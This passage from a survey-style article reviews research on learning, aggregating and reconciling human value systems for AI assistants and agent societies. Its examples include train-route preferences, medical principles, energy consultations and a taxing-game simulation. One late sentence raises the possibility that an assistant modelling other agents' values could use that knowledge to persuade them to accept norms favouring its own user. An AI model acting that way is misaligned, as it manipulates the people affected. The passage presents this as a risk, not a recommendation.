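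*P*(A over B) = e^*s*(A) / (e^*s*(A) + e^*s*(B))

For totals of 0.72 and 0.52, this gives a probability of 0.55, a weak preference for trip A. Training moves the probability towards the person's answer, whereas the three measures depend only on which option the model favours.

The program starts with random scores and weights. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices, then adjusts the scores and weights to fit the new groups better, and repeats both steps. It penalizes mistakes on single values and raises the penalty whenever coherence falls below the best level so far. Because this can settle on a mediocre solution, the program keeps several solutions at once. It alters some of them at random, for example by adding or removing a group, and discards the worst.

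### What 388 train passengers preferred

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried the method on a Swiss survey in which 388 people each chose between two train routes nine times. The survey recorded each route's travel time, price, number of changes and headway, the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

The researchers had no answers from passengers about single values, so they generated these answers by rule. They counted the faster route as more time-efficient and the cheaper route as more cost-efficient. A route counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In 28% of cases neither route was better on both, and the researchers let the program decide which was more comfortable. The learned grounding reached a coherence of 1, which shows that it can reproduce the researchers'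 rules, but not that passengers understand comfort this way.

With three groups, the program predicted 84.5% of the choices correctly. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Group | Passengers | Weight of time | Weight of cost | Weight of comfort | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 2 | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 3 | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

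The groups are distinct, since even the two most similar would choose differently in about 43% of cases. But an assistant that booked trips using the second group's weights would get nearly two in nine choices wrong.

The researchers chose the number of groups. The program always used as many as they allowed, up to twelve, because extra groups let it fit people more closely. The ratio was highest with two groups, but the researchers preferred three because two predicted only 81.5% of choices, hardly more than the 80.7% for a single group.

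The program had no data on why people were travelling, so the researchers could use trip purposes to check the groups. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, which makes sense. Shoppers were almost twice as common in the cost group, but this is much weaker evidence because the group has only 38 members, about six of them shoppers instead of the expected three.

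The weights for comfort are harder to believe. When the researchers allowed only one group, comfort received practically all the weight. They suspect that this came from the 28% of cases in which they had not specified which route was more comfortable. Such answers about single values were supposed to keep comfort separate from time and price. The part of the program that scores comfort also takes time and price as inputs, so without those answers it could learn to score the cheaper or faster route as the more comfortable one. The largest group's weight of 0.92 may therefore partly reflect concern for time and price.

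The researchers also compared several ways of training the program.

| Method | Representativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups, scores and weights learned together | 0.845 | 1 for all three values |
| One group, scores and weights learned together | 0.807 | 1 for all three values |
| One group, scores learned before weights | 0.750 | 1 for all three values |
| One group, penalty for incoherence kept low | 0.895 | 0.64 for time, 0.90 for cost, 0.95 for comfort |
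| One overall score, without values | 0.964 | about 0.5 or lower |

Learning the scores before the weights lowered performance by almost six percentage points, which supports learning both together. Relaxing the penalty improved the predictions, but the program then often contradicted the fact that a faster route is more time-efficient.

In the last row, using values appears to reduce accuracy a lot. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's choices are too complex for simple values and fixed weights to explain. That may be true, but one overall score shared by all 388 passengers still predicts 96% of their choices. Either the passengers differed very little, so there was no need for groups, or the program memorised the answers, which would have been easy because each passenger compared different trips. A test on choices the program had not seen would have distinguished these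 explanations, but the study doesn't describe one.

### From single choices to courses of action

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to tasks where each choice affects what can be done next, such as a firefighter's. The grounding now scores actions, and the program adds up the scores over the whole sequence, as with the hand-written scores. Suppose two steps score 0.5 and 0.8 for professionalism, and −0.1 and 0.2 for proximity. The sequence then scores 1.3 for professionalism and 0.1 for proximity, and with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 its total is 0.82.

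Besides the grounding, the groups and their weights, the program learns a policy for each group, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It works as follows:

1. It learns a first grounding and a first set of groups from existing comparisons, until both coherence and representativeness reach 0.85.
2. It acts in the simulated environment, using the weights of a randomly chosen group and occasionally taking a random action.
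3. At regular intervals, it selects pairs of sequences from this experience and shows them to some of the people. For each pair, they answer which sequence fits each value better and which they prefer overall.
4. It uses the answers to update the grounding, the weights and the groups.
5. It improves its policies according to the latest grounding, and returns to step 2.

The new questions matter because a policy optimized for high scores will produce sequences unlike any in the original comparisons. If the grounding scores one of them too highly, the policy will keep producing it until someone's answer corrects the mistake.

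The researchers tested the program, called SVSL-P, in two simulations. The first was the firefighting task, with professionalism and proximity as the values and 15 simulated people who had five value systems among them. In the second, a car had to reach its destination (achievement) without endangering pedestrians (safety) or driving over bumps (comfort), and 28 simulated people had 14 value systems among them.

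The researchers compared SVSL-P with SVSL, a version of their earlier method that asks no new questions, and with PbMORL, another team's method. PbMORL asks new questions but does not look for groups, so they formed groups from its results. In the table, utility loss is the most total score a person could lose by following the best of the groups' policies instead of the best policy in a reference set. All figures are averages over ten runs.

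| Task and method | Groups found | Representativeness | Average coherence | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting, SVSL | 2 | 0.915 | 0.859 | 46.7 |
| Firefighting, PbMORL | 2–4 | 0.922 | 0.892 | 1.24 |
| Firefighting, SVSL-P | 4–5 | 0.968 | 0.959 | 0.17 |
| Car, SVSL | 1–5 | 0.771 | 0.695 | 18.6 |
| Car, PbMORL | 5–9 | 0.890 | 0.761 | 1.78 |
| Car, SVSL-P | 4–6 | 0.908 | 0.839 | 1.52 |

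These figures come from comparisons set aside for testing. In the firefighting task, SVSL-P was clearly the best and found nearly the right number of groups. In the car task, its grounding was again more accurate, but its lead over PbMORL in utility loss was smaller than the variation between runs. It also used only four to six groups to represent 14 value systems, so some people shared weights that did not quite match their own.

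SVSL shows why a grounding shouldn't be judged by its predictions alone. It predicted 91.5% of the simulated firefighters' preferences, but its policies still performed very poorly, with a loss of 46.7 in a task where good policies total roughly 4 to 8 points for each value.

SVSL was the only method that required a realistic number of answers. It learned from 100 overall comparisons per person and another 100 for each value. In the firefighting task, SVSL-P's published settings imply 400 further rounds, in each of which 11 of the 15 people judge 300 pairs. This comes to about 88,000 pairs per person, with three questions about each. Simulated people can answer that many questions, but real firefighters could not, and the researchers acknowledge that the number has to come down. Each question is easier than in PbMORL, though, because people never have to imagine weighing the values differently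 than they do.

The simulations also satisfied the method's main assumptions, since all the simulated people shared one grounding and combined their values with fixed weights. The results show that the program can recover such a society, but they are not evidence that real societies are like this.

### Formulas for four medical principles

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues admit that the neural networks that produce these scores are hard to interpret. A project with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona aims for formulas that people can read. The project concerns four principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes) and justice (treating people fairly). In *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues hope such a system could help staff decide when to follow a protocol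 and when to break it.

Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues first tried to write the formulas in discussions with three doctors over several months in 2023 and 2024, but this was slow and the result would have represented only three people's views. In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, they therefore propose a questionnaire for a larger group of doctors and nurses. Each question describes an invented patient, a medical action and the patient's condition afterwards.

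For beneficence and non-maleficence, a formula compares the patient before and after the action, using variables such as frailty, independence, emotional state and pain. The simplest version subtracts each variable's later value from its earlier value and adds up the differences. If an operation lowers pain from 3 to 1 but raises frailty from 1 to 2, the total is 2 − 1 = 1, so the operation counts as beneficial. Clinicians may disagree that less pain makes up for greater frailty, and their answers should lead to a better formula. The simplest version also ignores the patient's age, which is one of the listed variables, because it does not change during treatment.

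Autonomy depends on the action itself. The doctors identified three norms: inform patients about treatments unless they prefer not to know, respect their wishes, and do not pressure them. The medical team records whether an action respects each norm (1) or not (0), and one suggested formula for combining these scores is a weighted sum. With equal weights, pressuring a well-informed patient into a treatment she wanted anyway would score 0.67. This fits poorly with the team's view that some actions, such as misinforming a patient, are never acceptable. Using the lowest of the three scores instead would give this action a 0. The team had not yet identified any norms for justice.

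*Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) describes the study as ongoing. Doctors label each case according to whether the action promotes, demotes or does not affect each principle. An evolutionary search then looks for formulas that match these labels. It tries many candidates, keeps those that agree best, varies them and tries again.

*Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, May 2025) extends the team's earlier work. The program uses regression on the labelled cases to predict how well an action will fit each principle before anyone knows its outcome. It then discards every action for which another does at least as well on all four principles and better on at least one. A clinician picks one of the remaining actions for each type of patient, and these choices form the protocol. The paper contains no experiment and leaves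 the effect on the hospital's own protocols to future work.

Such a protocol can still leave in an action that violates a principle, so the team overstates its case when it writes that the protocol is aligned with all the principles by construction. Suppose that treating a patient against her will scores 1 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy. If no other action scores as high for beneficence, this one stays on the list even though it violates autonomy as badly as possible, and the clinician still has to reject it.

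### When people disagree about meaning

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people nearly agree on what each value means, and give medicine as an example. They cite the Hospital del Mar questionnaire, but that paper proposes a study of what clinicians mean and does not show that they agree. The paper on single agents acknowledges that the assumption can fail, and mentions uHelp's two ideas of fairness.

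Suppose that equal numbers of single mothers and volunteers judge which of two ways of sharing tasks is fairer, and that the two communities always give opposite answers. Any common grounding will be wrong about half of the people, so coherence cannot exceed 0.5. A developer could take this as a sign that "fairness" has two meanings, although careless answers would also lower coherence. The program would still produce a single score for fairness, because it sorts people by their weights and cannot sort them by how they understand a value. The 2026 paper suggests adding this second kind of sorting in future work.

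A missing label is harder to detect because the value it would name can be mistaken for another. Concern for privacy can look like concern for safety, and a train passenger's fear of missing a connection would count as concern for time, cost or, most likely, comfort.

### Limits of fixed weights

Adding up weighted scores implies that enough of one value can always compensate for a lack of another. Suppose a firefighter can choose between three plans. The first scores 1 for professionalism and 0 for proximity, the second scores 0 and 1, and the third scores 0.4 for both. If the weights sum to 1, one of the first two plans always totals at least 0.5, while the third totals 0.4. The model therefore predicts that nobody will choose the third plan, but a firefighter who insists on at least 0.3 for both values would accept only that one.

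Weights also cannot be negative, so they cannot represent the uHelp volunteers' objection to balanced give and take, which Osman and d'Inverno's scale can represent with negative numbers.

The values form a flat list, without general and specific levels. In the train study, comfort combines few changes with frequent trains. A passenger with heavy luggage may hate changing trains but not mind a long wait, and another may feel the opposite. A single comfort score gives both passengers the same balance between few changes and frequent trains. A developer could enter these as separate values, but the program would then treat them as unrelated and could not calculate how much a passenger cares about comfort as a whole. The groups don't add levels, because they sort people and not values.

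Finally, the program puts each person in one group, whatever the situation. Each passenger in the Swiss survey had a single trip purpose, so the time group may include people who put time first only because they were on business that day. Someone who pays for the fastest train to a meeting on Monday may want the cheapest one for a shopping trip on Saturday, and an assistant that had learned her weights on Monday would book the wrong ticket. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose switching between value systems under identifiable conditions, but leave this to future work. Comparisons from the same people on both kinds of trip would show how often switching is necessary.

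## Groups of agents with different value hierarchies

The train passengers in the Swiss survey could each take the route they preferred, but people who share a car must take the same route, and some communities need a single set of norms. In these cases, the assistants have to combine people's value systems. Liscio and colleagues place this aggregation step after identification and estimation.

### Disagreement over lists, meanings and weights

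Two agents may disagree about which values matter, what a value means, or how much weight it has. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing. The friends agree to consider power, tradition and safety. Each friend gives every value a weight and scores both options on it from 1 to 7. The table shows their answers for safety.

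| Friend | Weight of safety | Private car | Car sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 7 |
| Average | 0.375 | 3.5 | 4 |

Safety has the highest average weight of the three values, so a program that averaged only the weights would recommend safe travel without accounting for the friends' disagreement about which option is safe. Averaging the scores as well doesn't help much, because it makes the two options look almost equally safe, and only the third friend thinks so. The first friend gives the private car a 7 and car sharing a 1 on all three values, and the fourth does the reverse, so no change of weights could bring those two to the same choice.

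The friends agreed on their list of values beforehand, but assistants that learned their lists separately may have different ones. Suppose one of three assistants gives privacy a weight of 0.6 and the other two don't have it on their lists. If a program treats the missing weights as zeros, the average is 0.2 and the median is 0. But the other two users may care about privacy and never have had a chance to show it. When a value is missing from a list, the assistant should therefore ask its user about it before the program averages the weights.

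### One value system for everyone

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the value system that lies closest to everybody's own. For each number in it, such as the weight of safety, they choose the *x* that minimises

(Σ *s*ᵢ × |*x*ᵢ − *x*|^*p*)^(1/*p*)

where *x*ᵢ is person *i*'s number and *s*ᵢ is that person's influence, which may be the same for everyone. Statisticians call this ℓp-regression. The exponent *p* determines how much more a large distance counts than a small one. If three people give safety weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the results are:

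| *p* | Group's weight | Sum of distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Growing without limit | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

At *p* = 1 the result is the median, so the third person could lower her weight from 0.1 to 0 without changing it. At *p* = 2 it is the mean. As *p* grows, it approaches the midpoint between the two most extreme weights, however many lie between them. Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 utilitarian because it minimizes the total distance, and the limit of large *p* egalitarian because it minimizes the largest distance to any one person.

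These names can mislead because "utilitarian" can refer to different quantities. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) takes the mean of stakeholders' weights and also calls the result utilitarian. It defines a person's welfare as an outcome's weighted total under that person's own weights, so choosing outcomes by the mean weights maximises average welfare. Lera-Leri and colleagues instead measure distance from a person's value system. A developer who wants a "utilitarian" assistant therefore has to decide first what the assistant should add up.

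They tested their method on data from 795 residents who took part in the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, one of the two consultations that Axies used. Each resident had divided 100 points among six policy options. Earlier researchers had used these choices and the residents' reasons for them to estimate how each resident ranked five values and which values they considered relevant to each option.

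For every *p* from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness ranked first, nature and landscape second, and the other three values tied behind them. At *p* = 1, the first two tied. At the egalitarian end, all five values tied at third place, which gives a policymaker no basis for prioritizing among them.

The results for meaning were worse at both ends. Only 45.2% of residents made the most common link, between leadership and the option that the municipality take charge. Because no link had a majority, the group's value system contained no links at *p* = 1, as if no policy served any value. At the egalitarian end, every link had a strength of exactly 0.5 because at least one resident made it and at least one did not. Only the settings of *p* in between preserved any of what the residents had said.

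The second test combined the value preferences of 34 countries in the European Values Study. Lera-Leri and colleagues used the share of people who call religion important as a country's preference for religiosity, and counted everyone else as preferring permissiveness. This is crude, since people who care little about religion aren't necessarily permissive, but the researchers intended it only as a simplified example. In the table, a number above 0.5 means the combined value system puts religiosity first.

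| *p* | Equal influence for each country | Influence by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Growing without limit | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries' influence is based on population, which value wins depends on *p*. The last row is the same in both columns because influence no longer matters at that extreme. The 0.58 is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22), so those two countries determine the "egalitarian" result for all 34. Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to compare the results for many settings of *p* before choosing one. They add that the same *p* can be closer to the utilitarian end for weights and closer to the egalitarian end for meanings.

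Their method combines meanings and weights in two separate steps, and this can produce a decision that everyone opposes. Suppose two uHelp members compare rules A and B, and a program takes the mean of their scores and of their weights:

| | Weights (fairness, privacy) | Rule A (fairness, privacy) | Rule B (fairness, privacy) | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
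| Second member | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Mean of both | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Both members prefer rule A, but the combined value system chooses rule B. The first member hardly cares about privacy, yet her opinion that B protects it well counts as much as the second member's opinion that it doesn't. A program could avoid this by combining the members' totals for each rule, but it would then have a decision without a shared account of the values behind it. A program that combines the value systems instead should at least check whether the result contradicts a choice everyone agrees on.

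Totals can also be combined by adding or by multiplying them, and *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compares the two. Economists call the multiplied result the Nash product. If one plan scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for three people and another scores 0.55 for each, the first has the higher sum (1.8 against 1.65) and the second has the higher product (0.17 against 0.07). The paper applies both rules to 98,694 cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a system that lists the values for and against an action. The rules gave different results in 1,521 cases, or about 1.5%. That share is small, but an automated system might make millions of such decisions. The paper's evidence suggests that people find the product more intuitive.

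### Several agreements instead of one

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues object that a single consensus may represent nobody. They let agents form groups, each with its own value system. Unlike the groups that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learned from preferences, these groups can differ in what values mean as well as in how much weight they give each value.

Each agent starts with its own scores and weights, and with limits on how far it will concede on each. Two agents are linked if their value systems differ by less than the stricter of their limits. Each agent then repeatedly moves towards the agents it is linked to, while a second force, which weakens over time, pulls it back towards its original position. Links break when two agents drift too far apart, and new ones form when agents come close enough. In the end, linked agents share one value system.

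An agent loses more when the group's score differs from its own on a value it cares about more. If the scores differ by *d* and the agent gives the value a weight of *w*, the loss is (*d* / (1 − *w*))². A one-point difference in the safety score is therefore a loss of about 6.3 for the second friend, whose weight for safety is 0.6, and about 2 for the third friend, whose weight is 0.3.

The researchers used value systems from 876 participants in the same energy consultation. Nobody had asked them how far they would concede, so the researchers gave them all the same limits, based on the distances between participants. The strictest limits produced 45 groups, many with only one member, and looser ones produced eight, three and finally one. The researchers consider eight the best compromise. One of the eight groups ranked becoming an energy supplier for the whole country first, and another ranked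 it last.

With data from 36 countries, the method produced either 11 groups, two groups or one. In the two-group result, one group was mostly Eastern European countries, plus Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity. The other was mostly Western European countries and leaned towards permissiveness. The published results describe the more religious group as more accepting of divorce and same-sex parents. These labels are probably reversed, because Lera-Leri and colleagues' figures for Georgia, the most religious country, are strongly negative on both.

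Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that participants ended up closer to their own value systems than under the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues. Any method that allows more groups should have this effect, since a group of one fits its member perfectly. The limits on how much each agent will concede also protect people less than they seem to, because the procedure compares linked agents with each other and not with their own starting points. Suppose four agents who care equally about safety score a plan 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on it, and each will concede at most 0.11. Each score is within 0.11 of the next, so all four agents can converge on 0.35, which is 0.15 from the first and last agents' original scores.

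Several value systems are useful where groups can act separately. For instance, the municipality could offer different energy policies in different areas. But if a community needs one rule for all its members, the groups still have to agree on it.

Agents with different value hierarchies could negotiate. *Value engineering for autonomous agents* proposes that agents bargain directly over norms, while people decide which values the agents hold and what those values mean. Two agents can accept the same norm for different reasons, so they may not need a common value system. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues counter that negotiation scales poorly and often fails when a population is large or deeply divided. Deliberation among people is even slower, but it can change what they want. In Osman and d'Inverno's hypothetical example, the single mothers adopt the volunteers' idea of equal shares. Neither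 aggregation study compared its results with an agreement that people had reached by talking, so we can't tell from their data how much is lost by calculating a consensus instead.

### Matching values across hierarchies

Both aggregation methods assume that all agents use the same list of values. Agents with separately learned hierarchies would first have to work out which of their values correspond. Matching values by label would be unreliable because the same label can refer to different ideas, as with the two ideas of fairness in uHelp.

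Where values have groundings that a machine can check, agents could instead apply both groundings to the same records and see whether the results agree. Suppose one uHelp member asks for help ten times and never gives any, while the volunteers share the work equally. Balanced give and take scores low and equal division of labour scores high, so these are different values even if both agents call them "fairness". If every case that satisfies one grounding also satisfies the other, but not the reverse, the value with the stricter grounding may belong below the other in the hierarchy. These results depend on which cases the records contain. In a month when everyone asked and helped equally often, the two ideas of fairness would look identical.

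Merging the hierarchies can also create a loop, which Osman and d'Inverno's model forbids. If one agent has loyalty as a kind of commitment and another has commitment as a kind of loyalty, each hierarchy is valid alone, but somebody has to remove a link to merge them. Weights may also have to be divided. If one agent's "fairness" has a weight of 0.6 and corresponds to two separate values in another agent's hierarchy, that weight has to be split between them, and the hierarchy contains no rule for splitting it.

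It may be safer to keep both versions under a common parent, each with its own grounding and weights, as uHelp's general taxonomy does. That works if the communities build on one taxonomy from the start. Neither Lera-Leri and colleagues nor Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested any way of matching hierarchies that were built separately.

### Choosing norms by where they lead

Once a group has values, it can use them to choose norms. One way is to ask someone how much each norm promotes each value. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* formalises these judgements as "norm promotion functions", which a program can use to pick the best set of norms. Another way is to examine what happens under the norm. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) represents values as preferences and defines how well a norm aligns with them. These preferences can be combined over several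 agents and values.

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, build on that model. They simulate a society under a set of norms many times, score the final state of each run from −1 to 1 for a value, and average the scores. They then search for the norms with the highest average.

The example is a taxing game with 200 agents, of whom ten always try to evade taxes. The agents start with random wealth. At every step they pay taxes into a fund, which grows by 5% and goes back to them. An agent's tax rate and share of the fund depend on which fifth of the wealth ranking it is in. The game's four norms are the tax rates, the shares of the fund, the probability of catching an evader (at most 50%) and the fine.

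The researchers ground two values in the final state:

equality = 1 − 2 × Gini index

fairness = 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest fifth) − 1

The Gini index is 0 when everyone is equally rich and approaches 1 when one agent owns everything. To find good norms, a genetic algorithm starts with random settings, keeps the ones that score well, and blends them into new candidates. *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021), an earlier version of the work, uses 500 runs of ten steps to test each candidate and also reports how the best norms for one value score on the other.

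| Norms | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Best for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Best for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |

Montes and Sierra conclude that pursuing equality harms fairness, while pursuing fairness is fairly compatible with equality. Their measure doesn't quite support the first claim. Wealth is random at the start, so about 20% of evaders begin in the poorest fifth, which gives a fairness score of −0.6. Under the equality norms, the share rises to 36%, so the score is better than with no norms. It is still poor compared with what is possible, and some evaders become the richest agents in the society.

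The norms that are best for fairness show the danger of optimising a simple grounding. At each step, they take about 70% of the wealth of the two richest fifths, because evaders who escape detection end up there. The largest share of the fund goes to the middle, and the poorest fifth gets 2%. There are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of the 40 agents in the poorest fifth are law-abiding. The fairness formula leaves these agents out, and the norms score 0.93.

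The combined score for serving both values is the product of their two scores, kept negative if both are negative. The best norms reach 0.66. Multiplication prevents a high score on one value from hiding failure on the other, but it can also lower the combined score when one value improves. If fairness is at −0.5, raising equality from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the product from −0.1 to −0.4.

### Which norm deserves the credit

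A community that wants to simplify its rules needs to know how much each norm contributes. Montes and Sierra calculate this with the Shapley value (not a "value" in the moral sense), a method from game theory for dividing the gains from cooperation. The method switches on the norms one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each norm with the average improvement it makes when switched on.

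Suppose there are only two norms. Catching evaders alone raises fairness by 0.3, fines alone do nothing, and the two together raise it by 0.5. Catching adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 0.4. Fines add 0 if they come first and 0.2 if they come second, so their credit is 0.1. The credits add up to the total improvement of 0.5.

| Norm | Credit for equality | Credit for fairness | Credit for both combined |
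|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Probability of catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Taxes alone produce most of the equality. For fairness, the other three norms matter about equally, and each gets more than twice as much credit as taxes. Taxes can still be useful despite the zero in the last column, because a norm can help in some combinations and do harm in others. Without checks, for example, taxes make honest agents poorer than evaders. Multiplying the scores probably lowers the credit for taxes further, since taxes raise equality while fairness is still negative.

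Each column is for a different set of norms, the one that is best for that value. The credits also depend on the definition of "switched off", which here means no taxes, no checks and no fines. The calculation needs 16 combinations for four norms, and each added norm doubles that number.

### Judging a norm from another agent's side

Montes and Sierra score the taxing game as a tax authority would, with access to everyone's wealth and one definition of fairness. They note that the same method can score a norm for a single agent, using that agent's own understanding and ranking of its values.

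An assistant could use this to predict how others will receive a proposal. Suppose a uHelp assistant proposes blocking requests from members who ask for help far more often than they give it. It simulates the community under this norm and scores the outcome with the single mothers' taxonomy and with the volunteers'. If the scores are 0.8 and −0.6, the average is a mildly favourable 0.1, which reflects neither group's view. The assistant should therefore keep both scores, and could then look for a norm that both groups can accept, perhaps one that exempts older people.

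*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) takes a similar approach to choosing norms. It treats each value as a separate objective, whether or not the values are compatible, and includes both the values of the system as a whole and the different values held by groups of agents.

To judge from another agent's point of view, an assistant needs that agent's groundings, because with only the label "fairness" it would apply its own user's meaning. If other agents don't disclose their groundings, the assistant has to infer them. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes that agents build explicit models of others from direct contact and from hearsay. A punished agent could then infer the punisher's motive, and from that work out which norm it broke. A punisher could avoid wasting effort on an agent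 that will never comply, or make an example of one that breaks rules whenever doing so benefits it. The punisher's use of these models shows that modelling others doesn't by itself make an agent considerate. An assistant that knows what the volunteers value could also use that knowledge to persuade them to accept a norm that mainly benefits its own user.

### When norms and values change each other

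In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) argue that norms and values have to adjust to each other. Choosing the best norms for a fixed set of values doesn't allow for changes in the values. They describe a community of people, each with a software agent, and call it in equilibrium when members can follow its norms without acting against their values. New members, new technology and new laws can all disturb this equilibrium.

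Two processes can restore it. In norm revision, the organisation changes its rules. In value reflection, a person and their agent reconsider how they rank their values, or notice a value they hadn't been aware of. Ajmeri and colleagues think a community needs both. If only the norms change, the organisation keeps adjusting them to its members' passing preferences and may need ever more rigid or complicated rules.

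Ajmeri and colleagues describe two tipping points, one at which changes in values force a change of norms, and one at which a norm permanently changes people's values. Nobody has yet worked out where these thresholds lie, and they call for models and simulations to estimate them. Norms become irrelevant if they change more slowly than the world around them, but people struggle to coordinate if norms or values change too quickly. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, and one of its six open challenges is the lack of a common representation that would let a program compare norms and values.

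A value hierarchy learned once and never updated would fit badly into such a system. If uHelp introduces identity checks and privacy is missing from the taxonomy, the program will be unable to explain why members break the rule. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest treating repeated violations and complaints as signs of a conflict. Developers should respond to these signs by looking for missing values as well as reconsidering the rule.

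Updating the hierarchy from behaviour has its own risk, because the norm influences the behaviour. If members comply with identity checks because they have no alternative, a program that learns from their choices may overestimate how much they value safety and give it a higher weight, which then appears to justify the checks. Ajmeri and colleagues want measures that distinguish people who have accepted a norm from people who fear the penalty, but these don't exist yet. For now, a developer could compare members' behaviour before and after a new norm, ask for their reasons, and record when and under which norms each weight was learned.

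*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out that values and behaviour shape each other, which makes this harder. Some members, for example, may come to care more about safety because of the checks. Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, likewise criticise current methods for treating alignment as a one-way process.

A community can also reach equilibrium without reaching a good outcome, for example by persuading a minority to stop minding a rule that harms them. Ajmeri and colleagues say that some disobedience may be desirable and that value reflection must not undermine autonomy. An assistant that responds to every conflict by suggesting that its user reconsider her values would undermine her autonomy, even if the conflicts disappeared.

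### Values in groups of language-model agents

Language models make it easy to simulate a society, because a sentence in the prompt can give an agent a value. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) first tests how well prompts control a model's values. In the main experiment, pairs of agents with assigned values evaluate each other. Agents with similar values reported more trust and closeness, as people tend to. Language models learn from human writing and may just be reproducing this pattern, so the result is weak evidence about how people would behave. It is more relevant to communities of assistants built on such models. If assistants trust those with similar values more, uHelp's assistants could end up exchanging favours mainly within their own community.

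*Human Values Matter* (2026) examines how values misaligned with human values affect the collective behaviour of communities of language-model agents. Each agent receives an instruction such as "You prioritize Benevolence", along with its current state, recent memories and observations. Messages from other agents become part of its memory, so one agent's priorities can influence what another does next. The study uses Schwartz's original ten values and checks its findings on two further models from other developers. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) also studies the social dynamics of values among such agents.

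The trust experiment and *Human Values Matter* vary which value an agent puts first. This covers disagreement over the weights of values but not over their meaning, and neither experiment gives its agents hierarchies learned from particular people. A simple extension would be to tell every agent to put fairness first, give half of them the single mothers' definition and the other half the volunteers', and have them agree on a norm for uHelp. Repeating this with only the word "fairness" in the prompt would show whether the agents notice, before they vote, that they mean different things by it.
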